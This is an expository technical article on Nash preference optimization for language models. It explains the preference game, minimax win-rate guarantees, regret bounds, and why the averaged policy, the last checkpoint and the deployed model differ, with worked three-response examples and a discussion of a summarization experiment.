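# Which policy the guarantees of Nash preference optimization cover

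## The preference game and the promise of winning half the time

Nash preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on pairwise comparisons, which are judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The methods aim for a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model. Several theorems show that training can reach this aim or come close to it, but they cover different things: an ideal solution of the game, an average over every version of the model that training produced, or the last version. Users get one saved version, which normally answers each prompt once. How much of the guarantee applies to that version depends on what the theorem covers and on what happens to the model after training.

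The more common way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first trains a reward model to give each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores put all responses in one order, so they cannot represent a preference cycle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

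Preferences across a group can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three people rank three answers. From best to worst, one ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. If we pick one of these people at random, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1, each with probability 2/3.

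### Policies, preference models and win rates

A policy π assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy when it runs at temperature 1, meaning that it samples each token with the probability the network computes. The probability of a response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A preference model P(y ≻ y′ | x) gives the probability that response y beats response y′ on prompt x. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. In practice, it often comes from a second neural network, either trained on human comparisons or prompted to act as a judge. The theory assumes only that P is antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). A response therefore ties with itself at 1/2, but preferences can still form cycles,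 in which y beats y′, y′ beats y″, and y″ beats y.

The win rate of one policy over another is the average preference for the first policy's response over the second's, with each prompt drawn from a fixed distribution ρ and one response sampled from each policy.

P(π ≻ π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ], with x from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y′ from π′(· | x)

Antisymmetry carries over to policies, so every policy has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against itself.

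### Why one half is attainable

In the preference game two players each submit a policy. The first receives P(π ≻ π′) and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so whatever one gains the other loses. The worst-case win rate of π is its lowest win rate over all opposing policies:

w(π) = min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

No policy can have a worst-case win rate above 1/2, since the opponent can always submit the same policy. It is less obvious that any policy reaches 1/2. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, where A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.8. If a player must commit to a single response and the opponent sees it before replying, the player's best choice is B, which loses to A and wins 40% of the time. If the roles are reversed, the player can always find a reply that wins at least 60% of the time, so moving second raises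 the guaranteed win rate by 20 percentage points.

Randomizing removes that advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, once both players may submit probability distributions, the order of moves no longer matters:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) = min over π′ of max over π of P(π ≻ π′)

Call this common value v. By antisymmetry, P(π ≻ π′) on the right-hand side equals 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), so the right-hand side becomes 1 − max over π′ of min over π of P(π′ ≻ π). Swapping the players' names shows that this is 1 − v. So v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2. Some policy π\* therefore has a worst-case win rate of exactly one half. It is an equilibrium policy, meaning that if both players submit it, neither can do better by switching. The theorem requires randomized policies, which language models already provide because they sample their answers at random.

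Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) give a one-line argument in *COMAL*. The equilibrium policy π\* is a best reply to itself, so no opponent π can reduce its win rate below what it gets against its own copy: P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ P(π\* ≻ π\*) = 50%.

In the three-response example a few inequalities are enough to find the equilibrium. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of answering A, B and C. The policy wins at least half against each response when

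- against A: 0.3c − 0.1b ≥ 0, so b ≤ 3c
- against B: 0.1a − 0.2c ≥ 0, so a ≥ 2c
- against C: 0.2b − 0.3a ≥ 0, so b ≥ 1.5a

Together these give 3c ≥ b ≥ 1.5a ≥ 3c. The two ends are equal, so every term is equal, which means b = 3c and a = 2c. The probabilities must add to one, so the only solution is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Its win rate against A is 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the same sum comes to 0.5 against B and against C. Checking single responses is enough, because the win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of the win rates against the responses in it.

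| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Always C | 80% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.40 |
| One third each | 56.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 0.067 |
| (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The equilibrium policy protects against the best opponent but does not exploit a weak one. In this game, it wins exactly half the time against every policy, even one that always answers A.

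The last column gives the duality gap, the usual measure of distance from equilibrium. The duality gap of π is the most that any opponent can score against π, minus the least that π can score against any opponent. In this game it equals (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, where w is the worst-case win rate of π. This is twice the amount by which w falls below one half, so a gap of 0.02 means a guaranteed win rate of 49%. A policy with a gap of at most ε is called an ε-approximate Nash policy. Some papers, including *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), define the gap for a game whose payoffs also include a penalty, and that gap does not translate directly into a win rate.

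A reward model would lose most of the information in the table. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that Bradley–Terry training, with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data. If A, B and C appear equally often, B and C both average 53.3% and get the same score, although B beats C seven times in ten.

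The three probabilities in the example's cycle add to 2.1, which is more than any group of people with consistent rankings could produce. A consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the three links in the cycle, so the probabilities for such a group add to at most 2. The proof still holds because it uses only antisymmetry, and a learned preference model may well produce such probabilities.

### From voting theory to language models

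The equilibrium policy is older than language models. In voting theory it is called the maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that no other lottery beats on average. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace the usual definition to Peter Fishburn in 1984 and a coarser, majoritarian version to Germain Kreweras in 1965. Fishburn's version uses the size of each majority, as the win-rate game does, while the majoritarian version uses only which candidate wins. Under that version, the three majorities in the example count equally, so the lottery gives each option a probability of one third, which guarantees 46.7% in the win-rate game.

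In voting theory, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) also proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets two requirements. If two electorates each choose the same lottery, their union must choose it too. Adding variants of one candidate must leave the other candidates' probabilities unchanged, and the variants must divide their shared probability as they would in a contest among themselves. The requirement about variants suits text generation because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

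Machine learning researchers came to the concept through the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner picks pairs of options and sees only which one wins. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) objected to the standard assumption that some option beats all others. They proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that beats or ties every policy in a given class. They also let the best choice depend on context, such as a search query, which corresponds to the prompt in a language model.

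Munos and colleagues brought the idea into language-model training by replacing the reward model with a preference model and making the Nash equilibrium the target. They tested the approach on text summarization. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called the same solution the minimax winner, crediting Kreweras, Fishburn and Dudík and colleagues. Their main contribution was to show that training can keep a single policy and improve it against its own responses, a scheme known as self-play. This works because two copies of a learning algorithm that start from the same policy face mirror-image losses in a symmetric game, so they make identical updates and stay identical. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) later used the vocabulary of voting theory to make the case for aligning language models.

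Self-play proceeds in rounds. The policy after round t is an iterate, π_t, and the last iterate, saved as one model, is the final checkpoint. Training normally starts from a reference model, a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. Many methods measure how far the policy has moved from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ over y of π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

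which is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when π uses a response that π_ref never produces. From a reference model that picks A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy lies 0.087 nats away (the unit for natural logarithms), and the policy of always answering B lies 1.10 nats away.

### What "any policy" includes

The promise of winning half the time against any policy rests on three conditions, and each narrows it.

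Win rates here are measured under a fixed preference model. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned model must generalize from the responses, prompts and annotators in its data to new ones. If the learned model is off by at most 0.05 on every pair of responses, an exact equilibrium of the learned game still wins at least 45% of the time against any opponent under the true preferences, because a win rate is an average over pairs. A small average error does not guarantee this, because the worst-case opponent is the one that produces responses where the errors are large. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) therefore distinguishes the imperfect preference model available to the algorithm from the true one, and measures the duality gap under the true one.

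The distribution of prompts is fixed as well. If policies may treat each prompt separately, an exact equilibrium survives a change of distribution fairly well. An opponent could target any single prompt, so the equilibrium policy must win half the time on every prompt that ρ can produce. An approximate equilibrium's guarantee can drop much further. For example, a policy might be perfect on 95% of prompts but always answer A on the remaining 5%, where it faces the A, B, C cycle. Its worst-case win rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 48.5%, and its duality gap is only 0.03. If the bad prompts grow to half of the traffic, the guarantee falls to 35%. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) criticize the whole approach because optimizing an expected win rate can hide systematic failure on particular prompts or for particular groups of annotators.

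Finally, the opponents come from a limited class. Liu and colleagues admit only policies whose responses the starting model can produce, and Zhang and colleagues require every policy to have exactly the same set of possible responses as the reference model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes a finite class of policies for its proofs. In the example, if the reference model could write only A and B, always answering A would be the equilibrium and the guarantee would hold within the class, but C would still beat it 80% of the time.

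A neural language model gives almost every string some positive probability, so the formal condition excludes little. Sampling is the harder constraint. If the reference model writes C once in a hundred attempts on average, a batch of one hundred samples misses it 37% of the time. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* uses a quantity called universal coverage for this problem, based on how strongly a policy can concentrate on responses relative to the reference model. The larger universal coverage is, the harder it is to recover an equilibrium policy from the reference model's samples.

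### Four objects of the theorems, and the deployed policy

Under these conditions, a theorem may still be about any of four policies. The minimax argument is about the exact equilibrium, π\*. It proves that such a policy exists but gives no procedure for training one. There may be more than one exact equilibrium when some comparisons are tied.

Results about self-play, such as the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, often concern the averaged policy, which picks one iterate at random and uses it to generate the whole response. Liu and colleagues remark that practitioners do not use this averaged policy.

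Other theorems show that the last iterate, π_t itself, approaches an equilibrium as training continues. Liu and colleagues proved this for the original game, whose only payoffs are win rates, assuming that some equilibrium uses every response the starting model can produce. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved fast convergence for a different algorithm under a similar assumption.

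The regularized equilibrium solves a modified game, in which τ times the KL divergence from the reference model is subtracted from each player's payoff. Munos and colleagues showed that this equilibrium is unique and that the last iterate of their algorithm converges to it. It generally differs from π\*, and, as Liu and colleagues stress, it is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time.

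The literature does not always distinguish the regularized equilibrium from an equilibrium of the original game. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether the average or the last iterate converges, and write that with last-iterate convergence the final model inherits the stability of the equilibrium. Their last-iterate group includes the method of Zhang and colleagues, which converges to the regularized equilibrium, and that of Liu and colleagues, which converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Only an equilibrium of the original game guarantees a win rate of at least 50%.

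The deployed policy is the distribution of responses that users receive, and it may differ from all four. It comes from one checkpoint after a finite number of rounds and from decoding settings that can change the probabilities the network computes. Even if a checkpoint had reached (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) exactly, setting it to return the most probable response would make it answer B every time and guarantee a 40% win rate.

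## The averaged policy and what it would take to deploy it

The most general guarantee for self-play comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions made before their consequences are known. It holds for any training method with small regret (defined below). But it covers only the averaged policy, which generates each response with a randomly drawn iterate, and not the final checkpoint.

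### Regret and multiplicative weights

In round t of self-play, the policy π_t meets its own copy and so wins exactly half the time. Some fixed policy might have done better against the same sequence of opponents. Regret is the number of extra wins that the best such policy would have collected over T rounds:

R_T = max over π of [ P(π ≻ π_1) + … + P(π ≻ π_T) ] − T/2

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret, R_T / T, goes to zero as T grows, whatever opponents it faces. The standard example is the multiplicative-weights update, also called Hedge. With the prompt left out of the notation, it is

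π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) / Z_t

P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy, η is a step size, and Z_t makes the probabilities add to one. The update shifts probability toward responses that do well against the current policy.

In the earlier three-response game (A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%), a policy can start by giving each response a probability of one third. Against this policy, A wins 43.3% of the time, while B and C each win 53.3%. With η = 1, the update lowers A's probability to 31.1% and raises B's and C's to 34.4% each. Against the updated policy, B wins 53.8% of the time, but C wins only 52.5% because A, which it usually beats, has become rarer.

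A short calculation bounds the regret. For any fixed policy π, one update changes the KL divergence from π to the iterate by

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π ≻ π_t)

Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. The win rates in the exponent lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Adding up all T rounds and dropping the last KL term, which cannot be negative, leaves

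R_T ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1) / η + ηT/8

where π is the best fixed policy. The best choice of η makes the average regret at most √( KL(π ‖ π_1) / 2T ). In the three-response game the best fixed policy can be a single response, so the KL term is log 3, or about 1.10. After 100 rounds the average regret is at most 0.074, and after 10,000 rounds at most 0.0074. For a language model the KL term is the negative log-probability of a whole response under the starting model, which is far larger.

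### The step that needs the average

Write π̄ for the averaged policy. For any opponent π,

1. P(π̄ ≻ π) = (1/T) Σ P(π_t ≻ π)
2. = 1 − (1/T) Σ P(π ≻ π_t)
3. ≥ 1 − (1/2 + R_T/T) = 1/2 − R_T/T

Line 1 holds because each iterate generates a fraction 1/T of π̄'s responses. Line 2 follows from antisymmetry, and line 3 from the definition of regret. The opponent was arbitrary, so the worst-case win rate of π̄ is at least one half minus the average regret.

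Line 1 requires the averaged policy π̄. Regret bounds only the total over all rounds, so individual rounds can still be bad. If we replace π̄ with π_T, the proof fails at this line, because we know only that P(π_T ≻ π) is one of T numbers whose mean is at least 1/2 − R_T/T.

Suppose that three rounds of training produced "always A", "always B" and "always C". Against these three opponents, A would have collected 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3 wins, and B and C 1.6 each. The policies themselves collected 1.5, because each wins half the time against itself, so the regret is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, or 0.033 per round. The averaged policy gives each response a probability of one third, and its worst-case win rate is 46.7%, or 1/2 − 0.033. The three iterates have worst-case win rates of 20%, 40% and 30%. The match between the averaged policy's win rate and the regret is exact because we computed the regret itself;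 theorems give an inequality because they only bound it from above.

Mixing helps because the opponent doesn't know which iterate will answer. An opponent who knew could exploit that iterate like any other single policy, so the draw must be fresh for each response and hidden from the opponent. Against a fixed opponent, mixing brings no gain, because the average wins at the mean rate of the iterates and the best iterate does at least as well. Against "always A", for example, the average wins 56.7% of the time and "always C" wins 80%.

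### What SPO and SPPO prove

Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). They prove (Theorem 2.3) that if a single copy of any no-regret algorithm plays against its own iterates for T rounds, the average of the iterates is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. They define payoffs as 2P − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so their regret and duality gap are twice as large as they would be in win rates. An average regret of 0.02 on their scale makes the average a 0.04-approximate minimax winner. In win rates, the gap is 0.02 and the guarantee is 49%, which matches the proof above.

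The theorem assumes that the algorithm receives exact expected payoffs in every round. An appendix extends the result to a finite set of policies and a single comparison per round, with a gap that still shrinks like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, about 1/T, for games in which one policy beats all others by a clear margin. In their proof, the probability of every other policy falls exponentially, so the last iterate is also close to an equilibrium, and averaging matters less than in games without such a winner.

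Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for language models, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It approximates the multiplicative-weights update by regression, training the new network so that its log-probability ratio to the old one matches η times the response's win rate, minus log Z_t. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that some network in the class solves this regression exactly. With η proportional to 1/√T, the mixture π̄_T = (1/T) Σ π_t then has a duality gap of order 1/√T. The constant depends on the starting model's log-probabilities, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be large.

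Wu and colleagues' proof applies a 1999 theorem by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire about playing against an arbitrary sequence of opponents. Setting each opponent equal to the current iterate makes the left-hand side T/2. The sum of P(π_t ≻ π) on the other side then becomes T · P(π̄_T ≻ π), by the same step as line 1 above. In their experiments, they evaluated the checkpoints from three rounds one at a time, but their theorem's guarantee does not cover any individual checkpoint.

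The theoretical and practical versions of SPO return different policies. The theoretical algorithm applies the multiplicative-weights update separately after every possible history and returns the trajectory-level mixture of π_1 to π_T. A trajectory is a complete sequence of actions, which for a language model is a complete response. The practical algorithm scores each new trajectory by its win rate against a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100, and uses that score as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. It returns the iterate that performs best on validation data. When there are prompts, it instead compares several responses to the same prompt, but it still returns the best iterate.

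Theorem 2.3 covers only the mixture. Picking the best iterate is a sensible engineering choice, but if the validation score is a win rate against fixed opponents, the mixture can never score higher than the best iterate, because its score is the mean of the iterates' scores.

One of the SPO experiments shows how much the averaged policy can differ from the policy at the end of training. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot under cyclic preferences, in which each final position loses to positions a little further round a circle. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the robot's final positions evenly over all directions. The robot covered the full circle only over the course of training, sweeping round it as the policy changed.

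### Four kinds of averaging

People use "average" for at least four ways of combining checkpoints, and only one of them produces the policy in the theorems. Suppose responses are two letters long, and one checkpoint always writes "a" while another always writes "b", regardless of the preceding letter.

Drawing one checkpoint per response gives "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time. This is the theorems' policy.

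Averaging next-token probabilities gives each letter a probability of one half at both positions. The strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" then each appear a quarter of the time, so half of the responses are strings that neither checkpoint would produce. If "aa" and "bb" tie with each other but always beat the mixed strings, this policy wins 25% of its comparisons against "always aa", while the theorems' policy wins 50%.

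Geometric mixing multiplies the checkpoints' probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescales the result. It favors responses that are likely under every checkpoint. In this example the mixture is undefined, because every string has probability zero under at least one checkpoint. If each checkpoint instead writes its own letter 99% of the time, an equal geometric mixture again produces all four strings equally often.

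Munos and colleagues use geometric mixing in their Nash-MD algorithm to build a training opponent from the current policy and the reference model. Their implementation mixes one token at a time. This generally differs from mixing the probabilities of whole responses, because the rescaling at each token depends on the tokens before it. They leave the size of that difference to future work.

Averaging weights takes the mean of the checkpoints' parameters and runs the resulting network. If a policy stores one score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, averaging the scores is the same as geometric mixing. In a network with several layers, the two can be quite different. Suppose a network's log-odds of "a" over "b" are the product of two weights, u and v. The settings (3, 3) and (−3, −3) both give log-odds of 9, so both produce "a" almost always. Their average is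 (0, 0), which produces "a" and "b" equally often. Weight averaging often works well in practice because checkpoints from the same training run are usually much closer together than this, but it still does not produce the mixture.

A token-by-token procedure can reproduce the mixture exactly if the weights depend on the prefix, meaning the part of the response already written. The probability of the next token is then

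π̄(y_n | y_{<n}) = Σ_t w_t(y_{<n}) · π_t(y_n | y_{<n}), with w_t(y_{<n}) = π_t(y_{<n}) / Σ_s π_s(y_{<n})

By Bayes' rule, the weight w_t is the probability that checkpoint t generated the prefix. In the example, both weights start at one half. After an "a", the checkpoint that generates "a" has weight 1, so the next letter is also "a". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) gives the same formula for games such as poker, where what a player has seen and done so far replaces the prefix.

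| Procedure | Output in the example | Checkpoints run per token | Covered by the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one checkpoint per response | half "aa", half "bb" | 1 | Yes |
| Average next-token probabilities, equal weights | all four strings equally often | T | No |
| Average next-token probabilities, prefix-dependent weights | half "aa", half "bb" | T | Yes |
| Geometric mixing | undefined, or all four equally often at 99% | T | No |
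| Average weights | depends on the network | 1 | No |

### When one policy can replace the mixture

Swamy and colleagues argue that nobody needs to keep the whole collection of iterates. They assume a convex policy class, meaning that a mixture of any policies in the class is also in the class. One policy can then assign each trajectory its average probability under the mixture:

p̃(ξ) = Σ over π of p(π) · p(ξ | π)

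Every win rate stays the same, because win rates depend only on how often each response appears.

This is correct for unrestricted policies. Their proof that the class of all history-dependent policies is convex averages the probabilities of the next action, while the formula above averages the probabilities of whole trajectories. The two are consistent because an unrestricted policy may use any next-token probabilities after any prefix, including the prefix-weighted ones. A language model sees the entire prefix, so it has the information these probabilities depend on.

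The policies that a fixed network architecture can represent need not form a convex class. For example, a policy with one adjustable parameter θ might answer "yes" with probability σ(θ) to a first prompt and σ(2θ) to a second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). These probabilities are both 50% at θ = 0, and they are 75% and 90% at θ = 1.10. An equal mixture of these two policies answers "yes" 62.5% of the time to the first prompt and 70% to the second. Only θ = 0.51 gives 62.5% on the first prompt, but it gives 73.5% on the second, so no value of θ reproduces the mixture.

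A large network with billions of parameters may come very close to a given mixture, but the theorem does not address whether a particular network will do so after training. According to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many analyses of Nash learning work directly with policies and leave out the network's parameters. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds that most of the algorithms were designed for policies with a separate parameter for every prompt and response, so using neural networks inevitably creates mismatches between theory and implementation.

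### Serving the mixture or distilling it

Zhou and colleagues list the guarantees of SPO, SPPO and ONPO as applying only to the average of all policies, which they call prohibitive to deploy because it would require storing and running every past language model. ONPO needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to reach a gap of ε, while SPO and SPPO need on the order of 1/ε².

The storage needed for the averaged policy depends heavily on the number of rounds. A model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The three rounds of Wu and colleagues plus the starting model make four iterates, or 56 gigabytes, which a commercial service could easily store. If each of 10,000 gradient steps counted as a round, the checkpoints would take 140 terabytes. Methods that train only a small set of added weights would need much less, since all checkpoints could share the remaining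 weights.

Only token-level mixing requires running every model. Drawing one checkpoint per response takes the same amount of computation as serving one model. But the server must keep all T checkpoints in memory or load them on demand, and it can process fewer requests together because each checkpoint handles only a share of the traffic.

The average also includes the early iterates. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, π_1 is the starting model, so a four-iterate average would send a quarter of prompts to a model with no preference training. Few developers would accept that for a guarantee that is weak after so few rounds.

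Distillation, which trains one network to imitate others, would remove the need for storage. Researchers have used it this way in games for years. In fictitious play, an older method related to self-play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. According to *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024), updating that average exactly means visiting every situation a player might face, which takes too much computation in large games, so researchers train a network to approximate it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual objective as maximizing the log-probability of actions sampled from all past strategies.

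For a language model, one would draw a prompt and a checkpoint at random, have that checkpoint write a whole response, and train a new model q on the response with the ordinary next-token loss. On average this loss equals a constant plus KL(π̄ ‖ q), so its minimum is the theorems' mixture π̄ if the network can represent it. A single checkpoint must write each response in full, because training on the plain mean of all checkpoints' next-token probabilities would teach the new model to write "ab" and "ba".

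An imperfect copy q of the averaged policy π̄ keeps part of its guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the win rates of q differ from those of π̄ by at most √( KL(π̄ ‖ q) / 2 ). A divergence of 0.0002 nats per response limits the difference to one percentage point, and 0.02 nats limits it to ten. These targets are hard to meet because the divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.0001 nats per token reaches 0.02 nats after 200 tokens. The actual drop in win rate may be much smaller than the bound.

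Heinrich and Silver tested distillation on poker. Each agent used one network to learn strong responses to the opponent and another to imitate the agent's past responses. The imitating network learned from a memory that kept a random sample of the agent's entire history. In Leduc poker, a small test game, the resulting strategies came close to equilibrium. Their exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent could gain, was 0.06. When the memory held only recent play, training diverged. A distilled language model would likewise have to learn from the whole training run, including checkpoints that a developer would normally delete.

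### The averaged policies in the summarization experiment

In 2023 Munos and colleagues directly compared last and averaged policies on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with three billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, and it matched human judgments on about 78% of a test set. All the policies started from the same smaller model, already fine-tuned on summaries, and trained for 10,000 steps. The Nash methods also included a KL penalty of strength 0.008 for moving away from that model, so they targeted the regularized equilibrium rather than the equilibrium of the original game.

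The averaging method, Nash-EMA (exponential moving average), trains a policy against an averaged version of itself. Either the last policy or the averaged one can be used at the end. Munos and colleagues tried several settings of the averaging parameter β and compared the last and averaged policies for two of them, 0.999 and 0.9995. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, which was given the post and two summaries and chose one. Each win rate is based on 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

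| Policy | Against its counterpart | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against plain self-play | Against the best Nash-MD policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last, β = 0.999 | 52.0% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 39.1% |
| Average, β = 0.999 | 48.0% | 97.7% | 47.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Last, β = 0.9995 | 34.1% | 96.1% | 32.0% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Average, β = 0.9995 | 65.9% | 98.0% | 51.0% | 48.8% | 44.7% |

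At β = 0.999, the averaged policy won 48.0% of its comparisons with the last policy, a tie within the margin of error. At β = 0.9995 it won 65.9%, and it also did much better against RLHF, self-play and Nash-MD. The preference model used in training favored the same policy in each case, giving the averaged policy 44.8% and 62.7% with the KL penalty included in the score. None of the four policies was close to unbeatable. The best Nash-MD policy, the last iterate of its own run, beat all four and won at least 53% of its comparisons with every other model in the study.

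These numbers do not test the averaged policy in the theorems, because Munos and colleagues averaged the network's weights, as their appendix shows. They note that the result is not guaranteed to be the mixture of past policies, since a network is nonlinear in its weights. They call it a first-order approximation and suggest that a poor approximation may explain why Nash-EMA lagged behind.

The average was not uniform over the run either. The printed formula is θ̄_t = (1 − β)θ_t + βθ_0, where θ_0 is the initial weights, although the text calls the definition recursive. At β = 0.999, the printed formula would put the averaged policy 99.9% of the way back to the starting model, which is hard to reconcile with its 97.7% win rate against that model. The usual recursive formula, with θ̄_{t−1} in place of θ_0, fits the results. It gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1,000 steps at β =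 0.999 and the last 2,000 at β = 0.9995, while the average in the theorems weights all rounds equally. The large gain at β = 0.9995 may therefore come from smoothing out noise late in training, a common benefit of weight averaging, rather than from the game-theoretic effect of mixing.

Testing the real mixture would require saved checkpoints but no new model. By line 1 of the proof, its win rate against any opponent is the mean of the checkpoints' win rates against that opponent, so weak early iterates can pull it down. In this experiment, the starting model won only 1.8% of its comparisons with the best Nash-MD policy. An equal mixture of the starting model and three checkpoints as good as that policy would win (1.8% + 3 × 50%) / 4, or 38%, of its comparisons with it.

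## Why the final checkpoint can be worse than the average

Low regret limits how badly a self-play run can do over all its rounds, but not in the last round alone. In a game with a preference cycle, the multiplicative-weights update can move the policy further from the equilibrium in every round, even while the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, small updates lead the policy to the equilibrium, and the final checkpoint can be better than the average.

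### How one update changes the distance to equilibrium

The regret proof used a formula for how one update changes the KL divergence from a fixed policy to the iterate. If the fixed policy is an equilibrium policy π\*, the formula splits into two parts:

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π\* ‖ π_t) = [ log Z_t − η/2 ] − η [ P(π\* ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ]

The first bracket pushes the iterate away from equilibrium. Z_t is an average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), and the win rates P(y ≻ π_t) average 1/2. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality Z_t is at least exp(η/2) and the bracket cannot be negative. It is zero only if every response wins exactly half the time against π_t, which makes π_t an equilibrium policy. For small η, the bracket is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates.

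The second bracket pulls the iterate back, because π\* wins at least half the time against any policy. But if π\* gives every response positive probability, the pull is zero, because π\* then wins exactly half the time against every response. If it won more often against some response, it would win more than half the time against its own copy, since it sometimes gives that response and wins at least half the time against all the others, which is impossible.

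In such a game, the divergence never falls, and it rises in every round unless the iterate is an equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and the step size is constant, the divergence grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, each round would add at least some fixed positive amount, and the total would eventually exceed the bound. As the divergence grows, the policy gives close to zero probability to at least one response that the equilibrium uses.

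### Ten rounds of the three-response game

In the game where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the pull is zero. The table shows the update starting from equal probabilities, with a large step size (η = 10) so that the effect is visible within ten rounds.

| Round | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Worst case, iterate | Worst case, average so far |
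|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.09 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 0.18 | 43.1% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 70.3% | 24.2% | 0.36 | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 89.6% | 5.8% | 0.55 | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 6 | 19.8% | 80.0% | 0.2% | 0.67 | 42.1% | 47.9% |
| 8 | 64.2% | 35.7% | 0.1% | 0.88 | 37.9% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.05 | 23.9% | 48.0% |

The policy first moves to B, which does well against the starting mixture, and then to A, which beats B. C beats A, but by then C is so rare that it takes several rounds to recover, and meanwhile the policy answers A nine times in ten. By round 12 the policy answers C 79% of the time. The average stays between 47.1% and 48.0% from round 5 to round 12.

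The iterate and the average depend on the same running totals in different ways. Let S_T(y) be the sum of P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 over the first T rounds, which is the expected number of wins beyond T/2 that response y would have collected. If the initial policy is uniform, the next iterate gives y a probability proportional to exp(η S_T(y)), while the win rate of y against the averaged policy is 1/2 + S_T(y)/T. After ten rounds, A's total is 0.199. Multiplying this by the step size is enough to give A 80% of the next iterate, but A wins only 52.0% of the time against the average because that win rate depends on the total divided by ten. If the totals keep swinging back and forth but grow more slowly than T, the iterates keep moving while the average converges.

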